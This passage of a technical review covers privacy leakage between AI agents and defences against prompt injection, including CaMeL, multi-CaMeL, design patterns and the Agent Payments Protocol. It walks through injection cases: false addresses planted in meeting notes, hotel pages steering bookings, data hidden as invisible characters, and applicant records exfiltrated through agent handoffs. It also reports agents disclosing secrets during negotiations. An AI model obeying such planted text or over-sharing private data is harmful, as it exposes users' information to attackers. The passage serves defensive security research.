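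Simple filters would miss most such leaks. Of the 226 leaks the paper sorts by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. The researchers used a language model to find the paraphrases. In a test, the detection system missed 7.4 per cent of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of harmless passages. The researchers call their leak rates lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms inflate the rates. If a run contained five harmless passages and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1-0.952^5$, or about 22 per cent.

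### Telling one agent to trust another

An agent may disclose more private data if its instructions describe the other agent as trustworthy. Xu, Qi and colleagues tested this in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), using 1,488 conversations across 19 invented scenes. One agent holds sensitive data and another asks for help. The researchers set the first agent's trust at levels they label 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 by including sentences such as "You trust Jay very much" in its prompt.

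They compare each reply with the minimum necessary information. In their example, a project manager needs the personnel cost for a budget. The total payroll is enough, so a list of names and salaries would go too far. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the holder reveals anything beyond the minimum:

$$\mathrm{OER}_\tau=\frac{k_\tau}{n_\tau}$$

Here $n_\tau$ is the number of conversations in a scene at trust level $\tau$, and $k_\tau$ is the number of those in which the output contains anything extra, whether one detail or a whole personnel file.

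Authorisation drift is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. With equal weights, it is

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\tau}\left(\mathrm{OER}_\tau-\overline{\mathrm{OER}}\right)^2$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{OER}}$ is the average of the three rates. DeepSeek's rates of 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50 average 0.347, which gives a drift of 0.0268. Despite its name, the measure doesn't track permissions or change over time. It also ignores direction. In one scene on the AutoGen framework, exposure fell from 80 to 40 per cent as trust rose, and the drift was 0.036.

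The table gives average over-exposure rates on AgentScope, the study's main framework, with the two defences the researchers tried on two of the models.

| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Authorisation drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.0243 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.0310 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, data split | 21% | 30% | 39% | 0.0055 |
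| DeepSeek, guardian agent | 10% | 33% | 40% | 0.0165 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.0783 |
| Llama 3 8B, data split | 15% | 25% | 38% | 0.0091 |
| Llama 3 8B, guardian agent | 9% | 24% | 36% | 0.0128 |

Raising the stated trust level increased average data exposure for every model. Exposure also depended on the framework. On AutoGen, DeepSeek over-exposed data in 38 per cent of conversations even at the lowest trust level.

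The splitting defence divides a secret among several holders, so a requester needs pieces from more than one of them. The guardian agent checks a reply before the holder sends it, and can shorten it, block it or ask for verification. When trust is high, both defences cut exposure by a fifth to a half.

At low trust, however, splitting raised exposure. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages that splitting requires, because their strict measure counts message metadata as slight exposure. The increase also makes the drift figure look better, because it brings the low-trust rate closer to the others. If DeepSeek's low-trust rate had stayed at 12 per cent, its drift with splitting would have been 0.0126, more than twice the reported value.

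The researchers also claim that trust improves task success and that the defences preserve it. But the figures they give for task success repeat the over-exposure rates, and they give no task-success figures for the defences. The study therefore doesn't measure how trust or the defences affect task success.

The trust levels only loosely resemble those in real deployments, where a company usually sets trust through credentials, permissions and default settings, as in the automatic teams of ServiceNow agents. A model told to trust Jay may also take that as permission to share, in which case it is following its instructions. The scenes involve passwords for a gold warehouse, a sunken ship and a colony on Mars, and the researchers turned off tools, network access and memory.

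The scenes also mix deceptive requests with ones that may be legitimate. Some prompts tell the requesting agent to obtain the secret by pretence, while in another scene the warehouse is on fire and the manager needs help moving the gold. Sharing the password may well be proper in that case, but the strict version of the measure counts any sensitive disclosure as over-exposure. The nearest real equivalent is probably a system prompt that introduces another agent as a reliable colleague. Developers who write such prompts have reason to test whether the wording changes what their agent reveals.

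Access controls are sturdier when they don't depend on the model's attitude. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes permissions that lapse when an agent fails reliability checks, but tests the idea only in numerical simulations.

### Leakage in negotiations without an attacker

A personal agent may have to bargain with other people's agents while keeping its user's secrets. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) simulates this in 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, none of them malicious. Each agent represents someone whose private information affects which deal is acceptable. In a negotiation over renewable energy, for example, one agent let slip that a large new project made the deal urgent for its side.

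The researchers ran the negotiations with and without instructions that named the private items and the penalties for disclosing them. The table gives the share of private items that leaked.

| Model | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

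Telling the agents what to keep private reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. With these instructions, GPT-5 fully disclosed 5 per cent of its private items and partly disclosed another 20 per cent. GPT-5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, so its lead over the other models is less certain than the general pattern.

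Few negotiations ended in agreement. GPT-4 reached agreement most often, in 13.5 per cent of negotiations without the instructions and 9.2 per cent with them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached agreement, although both leaked at least about a third of their private items, so disclosure alone didn't secure a deal. Juneja and colleagues also scored each negotiation's last proposal by how many requirements it met, and these scores tended to rise with leakage.

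They interpret this as a trade-off between privacy and completing the task. MAGPIE's design makes such a trade-off likely, because every negotiation has a solution once the private facts are known. *PiSAs* (2026), a later benchmark for agents that serve several users, points out that withholding those facts is therefore meant to block agreement. It adds that MAGPIE penalizes the disclosure of each private item without judging who may receive it, so telling an ally in confidence can count the same as telling a rival. MAGPIE therefore tests whether agents keep secrets under pressure, which is only part of contextual integrity.

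### Facts deduced from permitted documents

Some leaks involve no forbidden document or message, as in Anthropic's example of the agent that works out salaries without access to the personnel system. Suppose a budget lists the total pay of a three-person team as €210,000, and offer letters in a shared folder show that two of them earn €65,000 and €70,000. The agent can subtract to find that the third earns €75,000.

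Anthropic offers the example as an illustration and reports no such incident. It notes that there is technically no breach of confidentiality, because the agent had permission to read every document. There is still a violation under contextual integrity, because the subtraction gives the agent a new fact about the third employee on terms that nobody agreed to.

Several agents can do the same even if none of them has read all the documents. One agent might summarise the budget and another the offer letters, and both might send their summaries to a third agent planning next year's hiring. A filter that checks each message separately would find only permitted data going to a permitted recipient. Yang and colleagues add that a summary or a handoff can leave out why someone shared the data.

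A monitor that reads every message could notice the combination. But Yang and colleagues point out that wide oversight also concentrates sensitive data in the monitor, which becomes one more recipient. An attacker who compromises the monitor can read everything.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The studies measured different kinds of leakage on different tasks, so the table shows which remedies have evidence behind them but doesn't rank them.

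| Remedy | Effect on leakage | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the final answer (AgentLeak) | Answers: 48% to 1%; internal channels: unchanged at 31% | Not reported |
| Only the fields a task needs (AgentLeak) | Internal channels: 31.5% to 2.4% | 78.6% to 73.9% |
| No sensitive data between agents (AgentLeak) | Not reported | Falls to 35–65% |
| Data split between agents (Trust Paradox, high trust) | DeepSeek: 50% to 39%; Llama: 71% to 38% | Not reported |
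| Guardian agent (Trust Paradox, high trust) | DeepSeek: 50% to 40%; Llama: 71% to 36% | Not reported |
| Instructions naming private items (MAGPIE) | 4 to 10 points lower | GPT-4's agreements: 13.5% to 9.2% |

Sending only the necessary fields has the best evidence. El Yagoubi and colleagues built an interceptor that masked all other sensitive fields before a message reached the second agent or the shared memory. In a test on 120 tasks, it reduced task success by an estimated 4.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2). That loss might be acceptable to a hospital but not to the maker of a consumer assistant.

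The benchmark supplied the interceptor with the list of fields each task needed, whereas a real harness would have to work out that list from the user's request. For routine work, a developer can fix the message format in advance, so that a scheduling agent receives only a name and a time, with no free-text field that could carry the rest of the record. But a fixed format could leave out details the recipient needs, such as a patient's latex allergy when the clinic has to prepare the room.

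Splitting data between agents protects against one careless agent, but it fails if another agent is allowed to collect all the pieces. In the salary example, the data is already split, since the budget and the offer letters are in different places. Splitting therefore also needs a rule about who may combine the pieces.

Filtering by recipient comes closest to contextual integrity because it can share the allergy with the clinic but withhold it from the employer. The filter needs information about whom the receiving agent works for and on what terms it gets the data, and an agent's name provides neither. A model such as the guardian agent can make that judgement but may get it wrong. Software can enforce the rule more strictly if labels travel with the data. A test of such a filter needs at least three parties because, as *PiSAs* notes, "hidden from the other agent" and "inappropriate to share"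 become the same label when there are only two. The AgentLeak, Trust Paradox and MAGPIE experiments did not measure the drawbacks of strict filtering by recipient.

Separating sessions would let the user's agent write to his employer without any memory of the clinic appointment. El Yagoubi and colleagues identify memory as a path for leaks between sessions but did not test separation. In their experiment, every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the final answer, so clearing the memory alone would not have made any run free of leaks, but it would have limited how long the data remained available. Separating sessions also means the user has to repeat things the agent would otherwise remember.

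Separate sessions can also keep the budget apart from the offer letters, unless the task needs both, as hiring plans often do. In that case the company needs to either move the offer letters out of the shared folder or give the agent a budget that combines several teams, so that subtracting the known salaries no longer reveals what one person earns.

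## Separating instructions from data in restricted designs and CaMeL

Many agents have to read text from strangers to do their job, for example to work out a salary from offer letters. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, its design must make it "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. This rule also covers the agent's output, because an answer may contain a link that leaks data or an instruction that misleads another agent.

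The rule assumes that an attacker can fool the model, as adaptive attackers fooled the filters and trained defences described earlier, so it limits what a fooled model can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend agents built for one application, which can give up abilities the job doesn't need.

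### Six patterns

The paper describes six ways to apply the rule.

| Pattern | What it permits | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Instructions in outside content | Requests the developers did not foresee fail |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Tool calls outside the plan | Outside text can change what goes into a planned call |
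| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the agent treats another | A document can lie about itself |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Untrusted text reaching the model that has tools | The quarantined model can return false or harmful text |
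| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps outside the program | False values can enter the program's steps |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | The prompt affecting later answers | The prompt can still distort the first step |

Ten case studies show the tradeoffs of these restrictions. In one, an assistant finds and sorts files on a computer. It could commit in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, but a fixed plan protects little if each step is broad. A planted instruction could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

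Another case study covers an agent that answers questions from a database. If the model never sees the query results, planted text in the database can't reach it. But then the model can't check whether the results answer the question, so it can't try a better query if they don't.

Map-reduce suits an assistant that screens résumés. An isolated copy of the model scores each résumé, so a hidden instruction in a résumé can raise that candidate's score but can't lower a rival's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could also raise their score with a particularly good résumé. That comparison slightly understates the problem, because a successful injection can get a candidate credited with any qualification, even if the rest of the résumé is unpersuasive.

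An email assistant built on the dual LLM pattern can still leak private data. The quarantined model needs private emails to draft a reply, and a hostile message among them could make it encode some of that data in the draft as invisible characters. The privileged model never reads the draft, and a user who checks it before sending would see nothing wrong.

Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, either the user or someone whose text the user has pasted. In the paper's example, a chatbot uses the user's question to find the relevant parts of a medicine's leaflet, then removes the question from its context before displaying them. Every displayed sentence comes from the leaflet, but a manipulative question could still cause the search to leave out the warnings.

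Strict formats can narrow these gaps. A coding agent might see only a formal description of an outside library, with method names of at most 30 characters. In a blog post reviewing the paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) doubts that this is safe, because even a short method name can suggest a destructive command.

For a booking assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the dual LLM or code-then-execute pattern. A hotel might put instructions in its description for agents to always book that hotel or to take the expensive suite. Under either pattern, a quarantined model rates each hotel's text. The hotel can still use its description to inflate its own rating, but it can't add a step to the booking.

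### How CaMeL works

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, turns it into a working system called CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Willison calls the paper the first he had seen with a credible solution to some of the problems prompt injection causes.

CaMeL has two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the tools' output. To extract something from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value such as a name or an email address. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

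The interpreter also tags every value. The Sources tag records where the value came from, and the Readers tag records who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they only describe the value, and a policy determines whether to allow access.

This is a form of information-flow control. Under the usual rule, a value $y$ computed from values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ inherits all their sources, and only people who may read every one of them may read $y$:

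$$\mathrm{Sources}(y)=\bigcup_i \mathrm{Sources}(x_i), \qquad \mathrm{Readers}(y)=\bigcap_i \mathrm{Readers}(x_i)$$

Suppose only Ann and Bob may read the meeting notes, and only Ann and Carol may read a contract. A summary of both documents may then go only to Ann.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, one policy denies a password change unless the new password comes from a trusted source.

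### A false address in the meeting notes

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to Bob at the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
contract = read_file("contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes has replaced Bob's address with another and added an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The task then runs as follows:

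1. The privileged model writes the program before the agent opens the notes.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and tags their text with its source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes. Even if it accepts the attacker's instruction, it has no tool for forwarding mail. It returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from the notes.
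5. The program reaches the line that sends the email, and the interpreter checks the policy before anything leaves.

The instruction to forward the inbox fails because no line of the program does that. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The attacker cannot change the program by rewording the notes, because the model that wrote it never reads them.

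The false address gets further because the program was written to take an address as input and the attacker supplied one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a mathematical model of such agents, includes a similar case in which the injected text can't change the outgoing email's subject or body, but the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted tag. The policy then determines whether the message is sent.

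Two policies seem natural here. A source rule requires the recipient's address to come from the user. A readers rule requires the recipient to already have permission to read the contract.

| Address in the notes | Source rule | Readers rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's, and he may read the contract | Blocks | Allows |
| Bob's, but he may not read the contract | Blocks | Blocks |
| The attacker's | Blocks | Blocks |
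| A colleague's, and she may read the contract | Blocks | Allows |

The source rule stops the attack but also blocks the user's request, because Bob's real address comes from the notes too. The tag shows where a value came from, not whether it is true. The readers rule works well if Bob already has access, although it could still let the contract go to the wrong colleague, which would be an error but not a breach of confidentiality. If Bob is a new client without access, neither rule distinguishes him from the attacker, so the user has to decide.

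*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a more exact remedy. The system marks some fields of a tool call as protected, including the recipient of a message. A value from untrusted text can enter a protected field only after trusted code has checked it and released it for that one field. In the contract example, the code could look up the address in the company's directory and, if it belongs to Bob, release it only as the recipient of this email.

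Santos-Grueiro tested the system on coding agents in 400 episodes and observed no case of untrusted text controlling a protected field, an effect or the decision to act. The agents completed 231 of the tasks safely (58 per cent). He measures security separately from task success, so an agent that refuses to act can count as fully secure without completing any tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. Two studies from 2026 used it to test different parts of CaMeL.

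Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested the fixed plan under attack. They gave each setting an orchestrator and divided the tools among two to four sub-agents. They ran each of five models on 949 tasks with planted instructions. They turned off all security policies, so nothing checked the values passed to planned calls. The last column is for multi-CaMeL, their extension that also protects messages between agents.

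| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL prevented nearly all the attacks that had succeeded against the two most vulnerable models. GPT-5.5 had no room to improve on this test, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks may still succeed against it. Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 per cent. The zeros matter less than they would for a filter, because CaMeL protects the planner by keeping untrusted text away from it. The test mainly shows that the software enforces this separation in practice.

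Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks with policies on and no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 once under CaMeL and once under CaMeLoT, their extension of it. The table shows CaMeL's results and the tasks that both systems blocked.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed under CaMeL | Blocked by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Office work | 40 | 28 | 5 |
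| All | 97 | 49 | 17 |

Of the other 31 tasks, 22 failed under both systems because the program didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner might fix. Only CaMeLoT completed the remaining nine. CaMeL failed them mostly because its policies blocked them based on facts known only while the program runs, such as who could read a file.

The policies therefore blocked at least 17 harmless requests, or 18 per cent. Some of these blocks may be sensible, since a policy can't verify that nobody has tampered with a message. But the user would still have to approve the task or do it himself. The comparison included no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many of the 97 tasks this model would have completed without CaMeL.

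### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much a fixed plan reduces agents' success on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. On 112 tasks without attacks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models, the loss was 13.4 points. Better models seem to plan further ahead, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

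Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. In the hotel booking, the page may require a deposit. An ordinary agent can read this and add a payment, but a CaMeL agent can pay only if its program already contains a step for deposits. The privileged model could include that step in every hotel booking program, but it can't plan for every unusual condition.

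A second kind of failure was harder to notice. A sub-agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The parent had already written its program, which used this data as if it were correct.

The privileged model also has to write code that handles each tool's output without having seen any. The researchers therefore added a full description of the output format to every tool. This takes little work when a company owns its tools. Using descriptions from unknown third parties' MCP servers is risky, because CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted and a poisoned one would go straight to the privileged model. CaMeL therefore has to be combined with careful vetting of tools.

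*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent controlling a computer screen can plan everything in advance and still keep up to 57 per cent of the performance of large commercial models, given five attempts at each task. Many would expect a larger loss, since each click depends on what the screen shows. But it will be hard to persuade people who don't feel at risk to use an agent that loses over two fifths of its performance.

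A designer can recover some flexibility by letting the planner see a little of what the quarantined model finds. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that neither the dual LLM pattern nor CaMeL allows this. For instance, the planner could receive a yes or no on whether the hotel requires a deposit, then plan again. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, but the hotel would gain some influence over what the agent does next.

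### Choices and leaks inside the permitted plan

Untrusted text can also affect which of the plan's allowed steps the program takes. Suppose the program sends the contract if the notes include the legal team's approval, and otherwise asks that team for a review. An attacker who adds a false approval to the notes gets the contract sent without a review. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrated it on agents that control a screen and found that extra defences did not remove it completely.

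Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count branch steering as a breach of control-flow integrity, because both steps were in the program from the start. That follows from their definition, but branch steering may still harm the user. The safest programs therefore have few branches that depend on untrusted text, and none in which the text alone can skip a check.

Noninterference is a stricter standard. An agent meets it if changes to untrusted input have no effect on its actions or outputs, except perhaps on whether it finishes. Applied literally, this would rule out choosing a hotel by the price on its web page, because a different price would lead to a different booking. Useful agents therefore need exceptions, and someone has to decide which ones are safe.

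The tags can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets a variable called "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the notes mention a takeover. If they don't, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the variable keeps its trusted tag even though its value reveals that the notes don't mention a takeover. Programmers call this an implicit flow, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss it. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter, so it has the same gap.

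CaMeL can also leak private data when it retries failed programs. Whether a policy denies a call may depend on that data, so a series of failures and retries can reveal some of it. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't retry, which presumably means it fails some tasks that a second attempt would have completed.

CaMeL doesn't ensure that what the user reads is true either. The quarantined model writes any summary of the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make that summary false, as in Forcepoint's email test, even when every tool call is correct.

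### Writing policies and asking the user

Someone has to write a policy for each tool that can do harm. Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 such policies for AgentDojo's four small settings. A real company has more tools, and its policies would also need accurate lists of who may read each document.

CaMeL checks each call separately, so a policy can't easily require something to happen later. An example from computer security is a rule that an agent must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT handles such rules by converting the program into a map of every path it could take and checking the map before any tool runs. A rule for the email in the example would read:

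$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send email} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "on every path, at every step". The program for Bob breaks this rule at its last line. CaMeLoT would reject the program before opening the notes and show the privileged model the path that breaks the rule. The model could then write a program that complies.

In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result illustrates what the extension adds but doesn't measure how often users need it. CaMeLoT can't account for anything known only while the program runs. It fully reproduced 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies, and the rest still need CaMeL's checks. It also has to consider paths through a loop that may never occur, so it can reject safe programs.

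When a policy denies a call, the harness could ask the user instead of stopping. In the AgentDojo run, it would have asked in at least 17 of 97 harmless tasks, which is far less often than asking before every action but still enough to contribute to consent fatigue. The harness could use the tags to show the user that the address came from the meeting notes, a detail that a bare approval prompt lacks.

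Even a careful reader can miss something, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing an email by voice, on a watch or phone, is much harder than reading it on a screen. They would still have the user confirm sensitive actions, but as a supplement to a restricted design.

### Using a separate agent to isolate untrusted text

Dividing work between agents can improve security if the agent that reads untrusted text has little power. CaMeL's quarantined model is an extreme version, with no tools. In the hotel booking, the travel agent could start a separate reader for each hotel's page, and each reader would return only a price and a yes or no on free cancellation. A hostile page could misstate its own price, but it couldn't affect the entry for another hotel or send a message to the booking agent.

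This benefit disappears if the reader's output reaches a more powerful agent as ordinary text. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

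The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent. The orchestrator is that agent's user, so the agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it accounts for every attack in the table above that succeeded against agents running CaMeL separately. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool, some user request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can include any tool's result in their messages, as most frameworks allow.

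Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by splitting each handoff into an instruction, which the next agent's privileged model can read, and a set of variables, which that model can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they move to the next agent.

In the hotel booking, the travel agent's instruction might be "Pay the deposit to the hotel, using the attached details". It would attach the payee and the amount as variables tagged as coming from the hotel's page. The booking agent's planner would never see the page's text, and a payment policy could require the payee to match an approved account. The record of where the payee came from would no longer be lost in the summary. ControlValve limits which agent may act next, but not what that agent may treat as an instruction.

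On AssetOpsBench, task success averaged 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.85 points lower for the two strongest models. Most of the total loss in task success therefore comes from the fixed plan, and protecting the handoffs adds little. The design covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. Agents that exchange messages as peers or share a memory have many more places where untrusted text can become an instruction.

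Protecting each agent separately is still worthwhile. In another test, text planted in public data was meant to make a database agent open a private database. With CaMeL in each agent, the attack failed in all five trials. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that collaboration between agents can amplify a failure unless something keeps their messages, permissions and memories apart.

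### Use in real products

Google says the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired a safeguard for AI agents in its Chrome browser. *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (Gülen, 2025) reported in December that this safeguard, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the agent's tasks match the user's goals. According to Google Cloud, the critic sees only metadata about a proposed action and can veto it. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task.

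This design is looser than CaMeL because Chrome's main planning model still reads web pages and decides what to do next, so planted text can change the plan. The critic is hard to attack directly because it doesn't read the page. But it is also a language model making a judgement, and an action chosen by an attacker may look consistent with the user's goal. If the user asked for a hotel in Lisbon, a booking at the wrong Lisbon hotel might pass. The looser design lets Chrome's agent respond to what it finds on a page, which a browser agent has to do constantly.

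Many popular agents lack even this separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with access to its user's files and accounts, and three similar products. One of the three is designed mainly for security, and another runs an existing agent inside a protective layer. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input and enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

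The AI agent OpenClaw had over 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026, six months after its release, and more than 100 registered vulnerabilities. People like it partly because it can install new skills while it works, and marketplaces offer over a million of them. CaMeL's privileged model must be given its tools and their output formats before it writes a program, so an agent like OpenClaw would lose much of its freedom to add skills during a task if it used CaMeL.

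## The Agent Payments Protocol and the passing of authority between agents

CaMeL's interpreter can stop a payment because it records where the payee's name came from. But when the booking agent pays a hotel, neither the hotel nor the card issuer sees that record or the agent's program, so they need other evidence that the user wanted the purchase.

### Identity, permission and intent

A company that receives a request from an agent needs to know who the agent is, what it is allowed to do, and whether the user wanted this action. A digital signature shows who the agent is. The agent signs its request with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way. A scoped credential, which works only for stated actions, amounts or services, shows what the agent is allowed to do.

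A genuine signature and a scoped credential don't fully establish what the user intended. A planted instruction could make the booking agent reserve a bad room at 199 euros when the user's limit is 200. The signature would be genuine and the price would be within the credential's scope, but the user wouldn't have wanted that room. The account check in Google's ADK repository had the same gap, since it confirmed only that adk-bot had posted the command.

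### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to give merchants and payment companies better evidence of what a user approved. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that now develops it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Google released version 0.2 at the same time. Its main addition is support for purchases made while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

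AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection in today's agents, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol's checks therefore run in ordinary code and rely on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may do. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay.

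If the user is present, a hotel booking would go as follows:

1. The shopping agent chooses a room, and the hotel signs a checkout that states the room, the dates and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model.
3. The user reads the details there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates, and each includes a hash of the hotel's checkout.
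4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. The hotel compares the mandate with its own checkout, its payment processor checks the Payment Mandate, and both return signed receipts.

If planted text leads the agent to change the price or the payee after the user has approved, the signature or the hash no longer matches and the payment fails.

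A user who will be away when the agent makes a purchase approves "open" mandates, which set limits on that purchase. When the agent finds something within those limits, it signs "closed" mandates for the purchase with its own key. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's private key.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
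| What the user approves | The exact purchase and price | Limits on a later purchase |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface | The agent |
| What the merchant checks | The signature, and that the mandate matches its checkout | The same, and that the items and merchant are within the user's limits |
| What the credential provider checks | The signature on the Payment Mandate | Both Payment Mandates, and that the amount and payee are within the limits |
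| Where a misled agent can still do harm | In what it offers the user | In any choice within the limits |

Under one of AP2's two trust models, the company that supplies the agent signs for the user with its own key once the user has approved, and merchants have to trust that the company really asked the user.

The design also limits what each party learns. The hotel needs the Checkout Mandate, but the user's maximum budget is in the open Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. A hotel that can't see the budget can't raise its price to match. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows the hotel to process its own payments, which would weaken this protection.

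### What the mandates leave open

AP2 defines two limits on what an agent may buy while the user is away: a list of merchants and a list of acceptable items. A request for a hotel "near the conference" fits neither, so the shopping agent would have to turn it into a list of hotels and rooms before the user signs. If a hostile page has influenced that list, the user's only protection is to notice the problem on the approval screen. Developers can add other kinds of limit if they supply a rule for checking them. Distance from the conference would work because software can calculate it, but "quiet" would be much harder to check.

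According to the Agent Payments Protocol's documentation, a prompt injection may still lead an agent to choose badly, and the protocol relies on the limits in the user's mandate to cap the loss. In the documentation's worked example, the mandate lets the agent buy only one model of trainers, from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour, so a misled agent can do little with it.

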